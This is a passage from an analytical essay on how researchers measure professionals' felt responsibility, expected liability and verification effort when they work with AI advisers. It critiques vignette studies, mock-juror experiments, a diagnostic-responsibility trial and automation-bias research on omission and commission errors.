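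Even this reading depends on the slider's labels, which Nyilasy and colleagues describe in two ways. In the main text, the slider runs from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", so 47.81 would be a middling rating of one's own responsibility. In the appendix, it runs from "You" to the AI or colleague, so 47.81 would show how responsibility was divided between the two. The appendix is probably more accurate because it reproduces the questionnaire.

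The answers in Study 1 also varied more beside an AI (standard deviation 33.18) than beside a human (23.56). Some participants may have taken nearly all of the responsibility while others gave nearly all of it to the machine, a difference that an average can't show.

The effect was about twice as large in the later studies about the self, possibly because the measure changed. Participants in Study 1 used a single slider to rate who was more responsible. Those in Study 2 used three, to rate whom the outcome depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. The first concerns causal responsibility, and the third makes it hard to choose the AI, since it is unclear what punishing one would mean. A participant could move that slider toward the human without thinking the human any more responsible. If Studies 3 and 4 used the same three questions, the change in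 measure could explain some of their larger effect. Study 4 is the best place to check, because its self version used much the same discriminatory lending scenario as Study 1, but its effect size was 0.46 instead of 0.24.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. Participants in Study 2 thought that the human had more freedom to decide than the AI, and this perception statistically accounted for less than half of the rise in responsibility (5.33 of 12.15 points). Participants rated autonomy just after they had rated responsibility, so some may have chosen their autonomy rating to justify their responsibility rating. Two rival explanations had less support. Working beside an AI did not make participants feel that their self-worth was under threat, and the amount of mind they saw in their teammate did not explain their answers.

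The participants were members of Prolific, an online panel of people who take surveys for money. All were native English speakers, and Nyilasy and colleagues mention no requirement that they had worked in a bank. The studies therefore show how members of the public imagine they would feel as loan officers. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, that is, publicly fix their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The lack of preregistration matters most for Study 1, whose result (p = .036) might not have held under a slightly different analysis. In the other studies, p was below .001 each time.

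Some support comes from people who do make such decisions. Poznań University of Economics and Business's *Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the algorithm?* describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates. Managers took more responsibility for a possible breach of ethical norms when an algorithm had recommended it than when the human resources department had. There was no such difference in morally neutral scenarios.

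### Managers with somebody to blame

Other researchers expect professionals to use an adviser to get rid of responsibility. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested this on managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who each controlled a budget and supervised at least one employee. Each manager played the head of a business that made walking aids and had to set the next year's production. A marketing expert or an AI recommended a number, which the manager could change. The researchers deliberately made the recommendation poor, and they paid managers slightly more if the business made a profit.

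A manager whose forecast was more than 10% off had to write a justification to the board. But in half of the experimental conditions, the manager could avoid this by leaving the recommendation unchanged. Aschauer and colleagues call the adviser in these conditions "blamable".

Managers with a blamable adviser felt less responsible for the final forecast, whether the adviser was the expert (p = .001) or the AI (p = .010). The reported test statistics imply drops of about 0.9 and 0.6 standard deviations, which are larger than most of the effects in the bank studies. Felt responsibility was practically the same with the human and AI advisers (correlation −0.01). Aschauer and colleagues cite p = .979 for this, but that figure comes from an analysis of how much managers changed the forecast, and it tests whether the link between responsibility and those changes was the same for both advisers.

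The effect of blame on the managers' behaviour seemed to depend on the adviser, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak (p = .059). Managers changed the expert's forecast by an average of 5.05% when they could not blame him and by only 2.76% when they could. For the AI, the figures were 5.18% and 5.99%. So managers who could blame the AI said they felt less responsible, yet they corrected its bad advice as much as managers who could not.

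There are two reasons for caution. First, the way out removed the demand for an explanation. This changed felt accountability, and felt responsibility may have fallen only as a result. Second, only 143 of the 225 managers passed the comprehension questions, 87 with an unblamable adviser and 56 with a blamable one. If the groups started out equal, about half of the managers with a blamable adviser failed, compared with less than a quarter of the others. The managers who passed may therefore differ between the two groups, in which case random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

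Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga (2025), in *How Leaders’ Morality Influences Their Responsibility Perceptions When Relying on Algorithmic Advice*, start from earlier findings that people who follow algorithmic advice claim more responsibility for successes and shift the blame for failures. Their vignette experiments examine how this depends on leaders' moral identity, roughly how important being a moral person is to their self-image. The bank vignettes cannot test whether responsibility differs between successes and failures because all of them ended badly.

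These two lines of work seem at first to contradict the bank studies, and choosing between them would be a mistake before looking at what each one compared.

The bank studies compared an AI with a human colleague and found that participants felt more responsible when working with the AI. Aschauer and colleagues found that participants felt equally responsible with the AI and the human expert. The drop they reported in felt responsibility was between advisers who offered a way out and advisers who did not.

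The harm could explain why only the bank studies found a difference there. Discriminatory lending harms people, whereas a surplus of walking aids costs a company money. Poznań University of Economics and Business reports that managers distinguish between algorithms and people only when an ethical norm is at stake. If so, a study using a sales forecast should find no difference.

The timing differed too, since managers rated their responsibility before they learned the actual sales, while participants in the bank studies already knew about the audit. The managers had also settled on a number themselves, but the bank vignettes leave out who did what. Participants had to fill in the gap, and many may have assumed that a bank would not let an AI approve loans without a human's agreement.

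Felt responsibility probably also depends on how much freedom the human has. *It's not my responsibility* (Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) links algorithms that restrict workers' autonomy to unethical behaviour and to displacement of responsibility, which means treating one's own act as somebody else's doing. This fits Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation for their own result. If people take the blame because they see themselves as freer than the AI, they should take less when the AI leaves them little choice.

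People may also consider blame when they choose an adviser, and a vignette that assigns the adviser cannot reveal this. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023), 806 participants considered medical and financial decisions. They saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithmic ones, and this perception affected their preference for a human.

A researcher could test these explanations by changing the bank vignette one detail at a time. She might state that the employee approved the AI's recommendation, replace the slider with separate ratings, or ask for the ratings before the audit. If the effect disappeared after one of these changes, she would know that it had depended on the detail she changed.

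### What the public thinks of the physician

In the tumour study by Krügel and colleagues, participants rated the physician and the adviser separately, so the study can show differences in each rating that a slider would have hidden. Participants rated the physician's responsibility at 5.22 out of 6 when the adviser was an AI and 5.02 when it was a colleague, a small difference. They rated the AI's responsibility at 1.78 and the colleague's at 3.49. The physician's share of the combined ratings is therefore 75% with the AI (5.22 / 7.00) and 59% with the colleague (5.02 / 8.51). A slider could have shown this 16-point difference as a rise in the physician's responsibility, mostly because participants considered the AI less responsible than the colleague.

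Krügel and colleagues stress a different result. After a wrong diagnosis, the ratings of all the humans involved added up to 13.70 with an AI and 15.77 with a colleague, so they conclude that people attribute less responsibility to humans when an AI gives the advice. But the first total covers five human parties and the second covers six, because the colleague is human and the AI is not. The total was lower with the AI because there was no colleague to rate. The average per human party was slightly higher with the AI (2.74 against 2.63).

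Neither result measures how responsible physicians feel. The participants rated whether somebody else's physician "bears the moral responsibility" for the patient's treatment, and fewer than one in ten of them worked in health or medicine. They could all rate Dr. Brandt's responsibility a 5 even if she would rate it a 2.

Krügel and colleagues surveyed potential patients, whose ratings can also give a physician some idea of the blame to expect. Knowing this could affect her felt accountability, but a researcher would have to ask her to find out.

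### From the written case to real conduct

Peabody, Luck and colleagues (2000) reported the best-known test of vignettes in medicine in *Comparison of Vignettes, Standardized Patients, and Chart Abstraction*. They sent trained actors, unannounced, to 20 physicians at two American veterans' hospitals. The physicians also worked through written versions of the same cases. The physicians carried out 76.2% of the recommended steps with the actors and listed 71.0% in the vignettes. Their medical records showed only 65.6%, so the vignettes came closer to actual practice than the charts did.

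Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used Swiss towns that had voted on individual citizenship applications. They asked survey participants to judge invented applicants, then compared how much details such as country of origin affected these judgments and the real votes. The most accurate design showed two applicants side by side, and its estimates were within two percentage points of the real effects on average. Physicians could compare two sepsis cases in the same way, if enough details varied at once to hide which one the researcher was studying.

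Answers to vignettes do not always match practice. Mohanan and colleagues (2015) also sent actors to health care providers, this time in rural India, and found that the providers' treatment of childhood diarrhoea and pneumonia fell well short of what they had described in response to vignettes. Professionals can know what to do and still not do it, perhaps especially where nobody checks their work.

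All three studies compared answers with observable actions. Felt responsibility can't be observed the way a ballot or prescription can, so evidence that vignettes predict treatment decisions doesn't show that they predict this feeling. The nearest equivalent would be to give physicians the sepsis vignette, wait until each of them has handled a similar alert at work, and then ask the same questions about the real decision. Both sets of answers would still be self-reports, but the second would concern a patient the physician had actually treated.

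## Asking about liability and assigning it in an experiment

Physicians often bring up lawsuits when they talk about AI, but their answers to "Would you be liable?" may not reflect how responsible they feel. The question can also mean several things, although it seems easier to answer than one about a feeling.

### Four questions about one death

Suppose that the sepsis software warns about a patient, Dr. Ferrier dismisses the warning, and the patient dies of sepsis. A researcher could ask her four questions (the answers are invented):

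| Question | Dr. Ferrier's answer |
|---|---|
| Who would be liable: "If the family sued you, how likely is it that a court would hold you liable?" | 60% |
| Who should be liable: "Should the law make you pay damages for this death?" (1 = definitely not, 7 = definitely) | 2 |
| Risk of a lawsuit: "How likely is it that the family would sue you?" | 5% |
| Felt responsibility: "The decision to dismiss the warning was mine to answer for." (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | 7 |

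These answers are consistent with one another. Dr. Ferrier expects a jury to be hard on a physician who overruled a computer that turned out to be right. She thinks the law should excuse her, because six in ten of the software's warnings are false alarms. She doubts that the family will sue, because she told them honestly what happened, but she still thinks about the patient every night.

If the researcher had asked only "How likely are you to be held liable?", Dr. Ferrier could have answered 60%, assuming a lawsuit, or 3%, factoring in the 5% chance of one (0.05 × 0.60). The question should also mention settlements, because many more malpractice suits settle than reach a jury, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) note in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

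### What surveys ask

Surveys often ask who should be liable. In an American survey published in 2021, 57.3% of physicians and 66.0% of the public thought physicians should bear responsibility for errors in care that involved medical AI. Physicians were more likely than the public to name the software's vendor (43.8% against 32.9%) and the health care organisation (29.2% against 22.6%). The physicians' percentages add up to 130, so respondents could evidently name more than one party, and a physician who named the vendor was not necessarily excusing physicians. Her answer was also about physicians in general rather than herself, and she may have had a careless colleague in mind.

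Some surveys seem to mix the question of who will be held liable with the question of who should be. *Radiologist burnout* reports that 41% of respondents to a European Society of Radiology survey "foresaw" the radiologist taking legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% "favored" sharing it with the manufacturer. If the survey used similar wording, it offered a forecast and a preference as alternatives. A radiologist could sensibly expect courts to blame her and also wish that the manufacturer had to pay half.

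In a survey of breast imaging specialists, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. That comes closest to the question about being sued, but fear and probability can differ a great deal, and Dr. Ferrier might worry a lot about a lawsuit even if she puts the chance at 5%.

Percentages for loosely defined worries can also vary widely. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combines four surveys in which 132 of 275 respondents raised a lack of accountability for misdiagnosis with AI. The share ranged from 12% to 85% across surveys, and the pooled estimate of 38% had a 95% confidence interval too wide to be of much use (9% to 73%). The review suggests that people who know more about AI may worry less, since 77% of respondents in one survey were familiar with AI and 19% were concerned, while in another 28% were familiar and 85% were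 concerned. But in a third survey, where respondents were about as familiar with AI as in the second, only 35% were concerned. Differences in setting or question wording could explain as much of the variation as familiarity does. "Lack of accountability" could mean that nobody will answer for the error or that the physician will have to answer for it alone.

### Mock jurors

Researchers can learn what a court might decide by asking the kind of people who serve on juries. Tobia and colleagues did this in March 2020 with a national sample of American adults and analysed responses from 1,356 of them. Participants read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient.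 Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a high rating meant a low risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. These are the average ratings:

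| Participants | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts nonstandard advice | Rejects nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| American public, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print 60.07 for the German physicians' third rating. On a seven-point scale this must be a misprint, and 6.07 fits their confidence intervals.)

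Rejecting standard advice got the lowest rating in every sample. The American pattern has held up over time, as Tacconelli and colleagues conclude, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, or from 1.14 standard deviations to about 0.44.

Tacconelli and colleagues report that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were "statistically equivalent". Their test can rule out only differences larger than half a standard deviation, roughly 0.7 or 0.8 points here. They treat the penalty for rejecting standard advice as important, yet it was smaller than that in all three samples. So their results do not show that physicians can ignore nonstandard advice without any legal consequences.

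The vignette also has a flaw similar to the tumour study's. Because the patient always came to harm, the AI's advice was wrong whenever the physician accepted it and right whenever the physician rejected it. Participants may have punished physicians for rejecting good advice, even though the physicians could not have known it was good.

The American participants answered as potential jurors and the German physicians as medical experts, and all of them judged a fictional colleague or stranger. A physician could receive a perfect rating and still feel strongly responsible. Dr. Moyle felt responsible even though his reviewers found that any competent physician would have done what he did.

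Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked participants for something closer to a verdict. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that more than 1,300 people read about radiologists who were being sued for missing an abnormality. In a case about bleeding in a patient's brain, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist when AI was not mentioned. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

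Some participants also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. For the sepsis software, this rate would be 2.5%, since 4 of the 160 patients without an alert had sepsis. Among participants who read that both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share siding against the radiologist from half to a third.

Bernstein recruited "only everyday people", so calling these results "radiologists' perceived liability" could mislead readers about whose perceptions were measured. A radiologist who has never heard of the study may expect the AI to protect her in court, and that expectation, rather than the participants' judgments, could influence her work.

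Jurors also consider how the radiologist worked. According to *Medical malpractice and AI* in Radiology Business, the same team later gave the brain bleed case to nearly 300 mock jurors. About 75% found the radiologist at fault when he read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when he read it both before and after seeing the result. A hospital could therefore reduce its radiologists' legal exposure by requiring both readings, without changing how responsible they felt.

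### What clinicians mean by liability

In interviews, researchers can ask clinicians what worries them. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), Cooper, Haroon and colleagues interviewed 20 British clinicians about a tool that would help them choose treatments for patients with several long-term conditions. Three worried about the legal implications of not following its recommendation. Two thought the tool could help them legally by documenting the reasons for a decision. One family physician said he would feel comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for the tool's errors.

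American physicians raised similar concerns in Stroud, Curtis and colleagues' *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers interviews with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family physicians. One psychiatrist asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" This worry is about having to justify a decision, so it is closer to felt accountability than to felt responsibility. A family physician wondered whether a software flag would create liability if the patient it marked as suicidal seemed safe in conversation but later killed himself. Another psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". That is a moral judgement about the colleague, and it may not match what a court would decide.

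Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 clinicians, administrators and developers in one part of Britain's National Health Service. They report that 28 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes and 23 thought accountability should be partly shared with developers or the institution. These add up to 51, so at least 11 people held both views, an overlap that a survey allowing only one answer would have hidden.

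One doctor in that study said, "I'm the one signing the treatment orders", which describes a duty, and then asked how much of the blame would fall on the developers if the AI was wrong. Another worried that patients "might blame me, not the system", which is a prediction about other people's reactions. Neither doctor said how responsible they would feel.

An interviewer can check whether a physician who mentions liability means only legal liability by asking, "Suppose the law fully protected you. Would the decision still feel like yours to answer for?" A physician who says no was talking about legal liability. One who says yes may have been using legal language for a sense of responsibility that would remain even if the law changed.

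Expected liability deserves its own question because it could change what physicians do. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) argue in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* that physicians will rely more on AI tools if using them protects against malpractice claims, even when the advice is counterintuitive. Researchers who measured only felt responsibility could mistake caution about malpractice claims for a sense of responsibility.

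### An experiment that assigned responsibility

A researcher can tell physicians where responsibility lies, rather than ask them, and see whether they decide differently. Liu and Wu (2026) did this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited 105 licensed hospital physicians through Credamo, a Chinese online research platform, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Nine failed attention checks, which left 96, with 24 in each group. Liu and Wu say they used simple randomisation, but that would split 96 people into four equal groups only about once in a thousand attempts, so the platform may have filled quotas instead.

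At the start, physicians read and acknowledged a statement about how responsibility was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers. In the "full responsibility" group, the physician was responsible, and in the "equal responsibility" group, physicians and developers shared responsibility. In the "dynamic responsibility" group, reminders about accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no such intervention.

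Each physician then worked through ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. For each case, physicians gave a diagnosis, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7, and then saw a diagnosis and explanation from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2. If ChatGPT's diagnosis differed from theirs, they could revise their own and rate their confidence again; otherwise they moved on to the next case. Before the final diagnosis, the system also showed a prompt written for the physician's group to reinforce that group's division of responsibility.

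The table gives the share of correct final diagnoses and the calibration error, which is meant to show how far physicians' confidence was from their accuracy. Lower error is better.

| Group | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 |

The dynamic group correctly diagnosed about one and a quarter more cases out of ten than the control group (p = .004) and was better calibrated (p = .003). The equal group was worse calibrated than the control group (p < .001) and may also have been less accurate (p = .07). Full responsibility made no significant difference to either measure. But with only 24 physicians per group, the 95% confidence interval for its effect on accuracy ran from −0.089 to 0.098, so it could have raised or lowered accuracy by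 almost one case in ten.

Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility may have led physicians to leave some of the thinking to the AI. They acknowledge that they did not measure felt responsibility, so this is only a possible explanation.

The study's closest measure of felt responsibility was a rating, made after the ten cases, of how much of the credit for the diagnoses physicians thought was their own. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups both claimed less credit than those in the control group, although one of the two groups had the worst accuracy and the other had the best. Both also revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, with no significant difference between them. Credit is only a rough guide to felt responsibility, but a general loss of responsibility cannot easily explain why one group got worse and the other got better.

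The dynamic group may have succeeded simply because a reminder at the moment of disagreement made physicians look at the case again. A message that never mentioned responsibility might have done the same. Liu and Wu write that the division of responsibility was the only difference between the groups, but the timing of the reminders differed too. In their discussion, they suggest that prompts at the moment of conflict may work better than statements before the task.

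A follow-up experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a group of physicians who see a neutral message whenever they disagree with the AI: "Your diagnosis differs from the AI's. Please review the case before you continue." Suppose accuracy were 0.59 with no message, 0.70 with the neutral message and 0.72 with a message about responsibility. Then 0.11 of the 0.13 improvement would come from the interruption and at most 0.02 from the mention of responsibility. If the neutral message had no effect, Liu and Wu's interpretation would be much stronger, but they would still need to show that the responsibility message changed how physicians felt.

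### A calibration error that looks too small

The dynamic group's calibration error of 0.040 is surprisingly low for physicians who got 28.3% of their diagnoses wrong. Liu and Wu converted confidence to a scale from 0 to 1, coded each diagnosis as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and defined calibration as the absolute difference between the two. A physician who rates her confidence at 5 out of 7 has a converted score of 0.67, so her error is 0.33 if she is right and 0.67 if she is wrong.

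Suppose 0.040 is the average of such errors over all the cases. Even if the physicians had been completely certain of every correct diagnosis, which would make the error in those cases zero, their errors on the wrong ones would have to average 0.040 / 0.283, or 0.14, which corresponds to a confidence of about 1.8 out of 7. They would have had to know almost every time that they were wrong and submit the diagnosis anyway. If they had been equally confident in all their diagnoses, their average error could not have been below 0.283.

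A case-by-case average of 0.040 is mathematically possible but very implausible. Liu and Wu more likely averaged confidence and accuracy over the ten cases first, then subtracted. The two methods can give very different results. For a physician who gets seven of ten cases right and has a converted confidence of 0.75 in all of them, subtracting the averages gives an error of 0.05 (0.75 − 0.70), while averaging the case-by-case errors gives 0.40 (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75).

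They may also have kept the sign of the difference, so that overconfident physicians had positive scores and underconfident ones negative scores. The standard deviation in the dynamic group was 0.084, about twice the average, which is common when scores can be negative and unusual when they can't. If so, adding each group's calibration score to its accuracy gives its average confidence:

| Group | Accuracy | Implied confidence |
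|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.742 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.789 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.879 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.757 |

These confidence levels are believable, but they make the calibration result less impressive. The dynamic group would have been about as confident as the control group (0.757 against 0.742), and its calibration would have improved almost entirely because it got more diagnoses right. The accuracy and calibration results would then reflect the same improvement. The equal group, however, would have been more confident than the control group but less accurate. Liu and Wu could settle the question by publishing the confidence and accuracy for each case.

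### Checking that the assignment worked

An attention check shows whether a physician is reading carefully, but not whether she accepts what she has read. She has good reason not to accept it, because a statement on a research platform can't change the law and no real patient will suffer if she is wrong.

An experiment like Liu and Wu's therefore needs a two-part manipulation check. The first part tests whether physicians took in what the instructions said about responsibility: "According to the instructions, who was responsible for the final diagnosis?" The answer options should include "The instructions did not say", which is correct for the control group. The second part measures felt responsibility with the same items in every group, such as "The final diagnosis was mine to answer for."

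Suppose average felt responsibility were 6.2 out of 7 in the control group, 6.3 in the full responsibility group and 4.9 in the equal responsibility group. Nearly everybody might have answered the first part correctly, but the full responsibility statement would have barely raised felt responsibility, because physicians already felt responsible without it. We could not conclude from that group's unchanged accuracy that making physicians feel more responsible doesn't help.

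It is less clear when to ask. Asking before the ten cases reminds every physician of responsibility, including the control group, who were supposed to hear nothing about it. Asking after each case repeats the reminder ten times. Asking at the end can't affect the diagnoses, but the feeling may have faded by then, and physicians who often deferred to the AI may rate their responsibility lower to match what they did.

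She can avoid most of these problems by first running the check on physicians who will not take part in the main experiment. Each physician reads one of the statements, works on a single case in which the AI disagrees with them, sees their group's message if it has one, and immediately rates their felt responsibility. It does not matter if the questions would have made these physicians more careful in later cases, because they will not see any.

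The physicians in the main experiment answer the same questions once, after the tenth case and before they learn how many diagnoses they got right. The felt responsibility items should come first, since asking about the instructions first would remind the physicians of the answer the researcher expects. She should also keep physicians who fail the question about the instructions in the main analysis. Dropping them could make the groups unequal, the same problem as in the study of managers with a blamable adviser.

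A researcher can use a pilot to test whether the questions themselves change behaviour. A randomly chosen half of the physicians answer the felt responsibility items after the fifth case, and the other half answer them only at the end. If the physicians who were asked earlier get 68% of the last five cases right, the others get 60%, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, then asking about responsibility has improved their diagnoses.

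## Recording whether professionals check the advice

A researcher who worries that her questions will make physicians more careful can instead record what they do. The usual behavioural proxy for felt responsibility is verification effort, the work a person does to check advice against other information before deciding. A physician who sees the sepsis alert might open the blood results, reread the nurse's notes, listen to the patient's lungs or call a colleague. The hospital's computers record only some of these checks.

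### What leaves a trace

| What the researcher records | What she needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | A log of clicks in the patient's record | What the physician already knew or learned at the bedside |
| Share of necessary checks completed | The same log, and an expert list of the checks each case requires | Whether she understood what she opened |
| Time before deciding | The times of the alert and the order | What she was doing in the meantime |
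| Eye movements | An eye tracker (a camera that follows the gaze) and a map of the screen | Whether she took in what she looked at |
| Second opinions | Call and message logs, or an observer in the room | Whether she wanted advice or somebody to share the blame |
| Written reasons | A box in the software that asks why she followed or dismissed the alert | Checks she made but did not mention, and reasons she would not put in writing |

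Click logs work best when information stays hidden until somebody opens it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life support system. An automated aid reported and diagnosed faults. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and graphs for ten seconds each. For every diagnosis, the researchers divided the number of relevant readings a student had opened by the number needed to verify it. A student who opened three of the four readings needed would score 0.75, however many irrelevant ones she also opened. The average score was 0.60.

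Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, refined this score in a similar experiment with 56 students by separating necessary readings from merely useful ones. Over time, students opened fewer of the useful readings but still opened 93.5% of the necessary ones. They had mostly learned what they could skip, so a plain count of clicks would have made them look increasingly careless.

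The time professionals spend on a decision is easy to record but hard to interpret. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with suggestions from an AI. When the AI gave a low confidence score, the clinicians took longer and agreed with it less. They may have examined those images more carefully, but they worked online without supervision, so some of the extra time could have been hesitation or interruptions.

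The result can also depend on what the researcher divides the checking time by. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, logged how long 120 Australian medical students spent reading a drug reference while they prescribed for invented patients. In cases where students opened the reference, they spent 33.6% of their time in it when prescribing three medicines and 19.5% when prescribing eight. But the eight-medicine cases took about twice as long (a median of 5:25 minutes against 2:45). Multiplying these figures gives a total reading time that hardly changed, from roughly 55 seconds to 63, while reading time per medicine fell from about 18 seconds to 8.

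Written reasons and second opinions are harder to interpret if a hospital requires them, because the records then mostly show who follows the rules. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* lists both as recommended safeguards, with clinicians giving a reason when they override a recommendation and a second person independently checking high-risk decisions. Requiring a reason only for dismissing an alert also makes it easier to accept the alert than to dismiss it.

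### Planting missing and wrong advice

A physician can check many results and still miss the one that matters. To find out how often this happens, researchers plant mistakes in the advice and count two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it, such as sending home one of the four patients who had sepsis but no alert. A commission error is following wrong automated advice even though other information contradicts it, such as giving fluids to a patient whose test results clearly point to something other than sepsis.

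Both definitions affect the study's design. Some physicians would have missed the problem anyway, so the researcher needs a comparison without the aid. She must also make sure that the contradicting information was available, since following wrong advice is not a commission error if the physician had no way of knowing it was wrong.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) was the first report on a group of medical students who each worked through nine cases. Each case included one medicine that could seriously harm the patient. The software flagged that medicine in three cases, and in another three it missed it and flagged a safe one. In the remaining three, the software was switched off. Doctors and pharmacists helped to write the cases, so there was little doubt about the right answers. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally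 wrong and to believe the drug reference if it disagreed with an alert.

| What students did | Alerts off | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students prescribed the dangerous medicine in about half of the cases with alerts off, and the wrong alerts added only about 29 percentage points. A researcher who had only the last column might therefore mistakenly blame the software for all the dangerous prescriptions. The wrong alerts do account for nearly all of the omitted safe medicines.

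Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes five experiments. In the first, 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when they needed to press a button. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. Yet the students with the aid got more of the 100 events right overall (88.67 against 83.68). Responses to planted mistakes alone therefore aren't enough to judge whether people are better off with an aid.

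Researchers who plant several mistakes should also report the first one separately, because responses to later ones partly reflect how people reacted to it. In the spacecraft simulation, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Half of the students had already seen it miss two faults in training, while the others had only heard that it might fail. At the tenth fault, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had seen them. At the thirteenth, the rates were 22% and 18%. These percentages are rough, with about ten students in each group, but those who had only heard about failures seem to have watched more closely after a single one.

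What the students learned from seeing the aid miss faults did not make them any better at catching its false diagnosis, which 74% of all students accepted.

Researchers can't plant dangerous advice in a working hospital, so they have to look for mistakes the software made by itself. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners. Someone has to establish afterwards which diagnoses were wrong, and researchers usually have no group of similar patients whose clinicians worked without the software.

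### A partner, a prompt and a lesson

In a second experiment with the flight simulation, Skitka tested three ways of getting people to check. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map and also did multiplication problems. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. All the students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

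Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. The crews also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Average commission errors (out of 6) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| "You can verify the aid's instructions" | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| "You must verify them" | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| "You must verify them", plus an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them | 2.59 | 1.72 |

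Neither the partner nor the prompt significantly affected either kind of error. Skitka concludes that explaining the errors reduced commission errors, but merely telling people they must verify did not. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6.

The experiment was too small to show that the order to verify is useless. If each kind of training went to 32 crews, the 95% confidence interval for the order's effect runs from about 0.4 more errors to 1.5 fewer. The advantage of the explanation over the plain order is also less certain than Skitka reports, because her test statistic is more than three times what the averages and standard deviations imply. On those figures, the explanation still reduces errors more than the "can verify" training does, but its advantage of 0.72 errors over the "must verify" training could be due to chance. The experiment's other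 factors probably don't explain the discrepancy, because none had a significant effect.

Even the best group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. This fits *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, which concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The review finds this bias in both experts and beginners.

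Two people who share a task might feel less responsible than one person working alone, but researchers cannot tell from a crew's errors whether its members did. In the first experiment, however, students who said that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors.

### Looking without noticing

The prescribing logs show which references students opened as well as how many. With alerts off, students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine in 47% of cases. When the software failed to flag that medicine, they opened its reference in only 15% of cases, but in 49% they opened the reference for the safe medicine that the software had wrongly flagged. A researcher who counted only the total number of references opened could have missed that the alerts changed which medicines students looked up.

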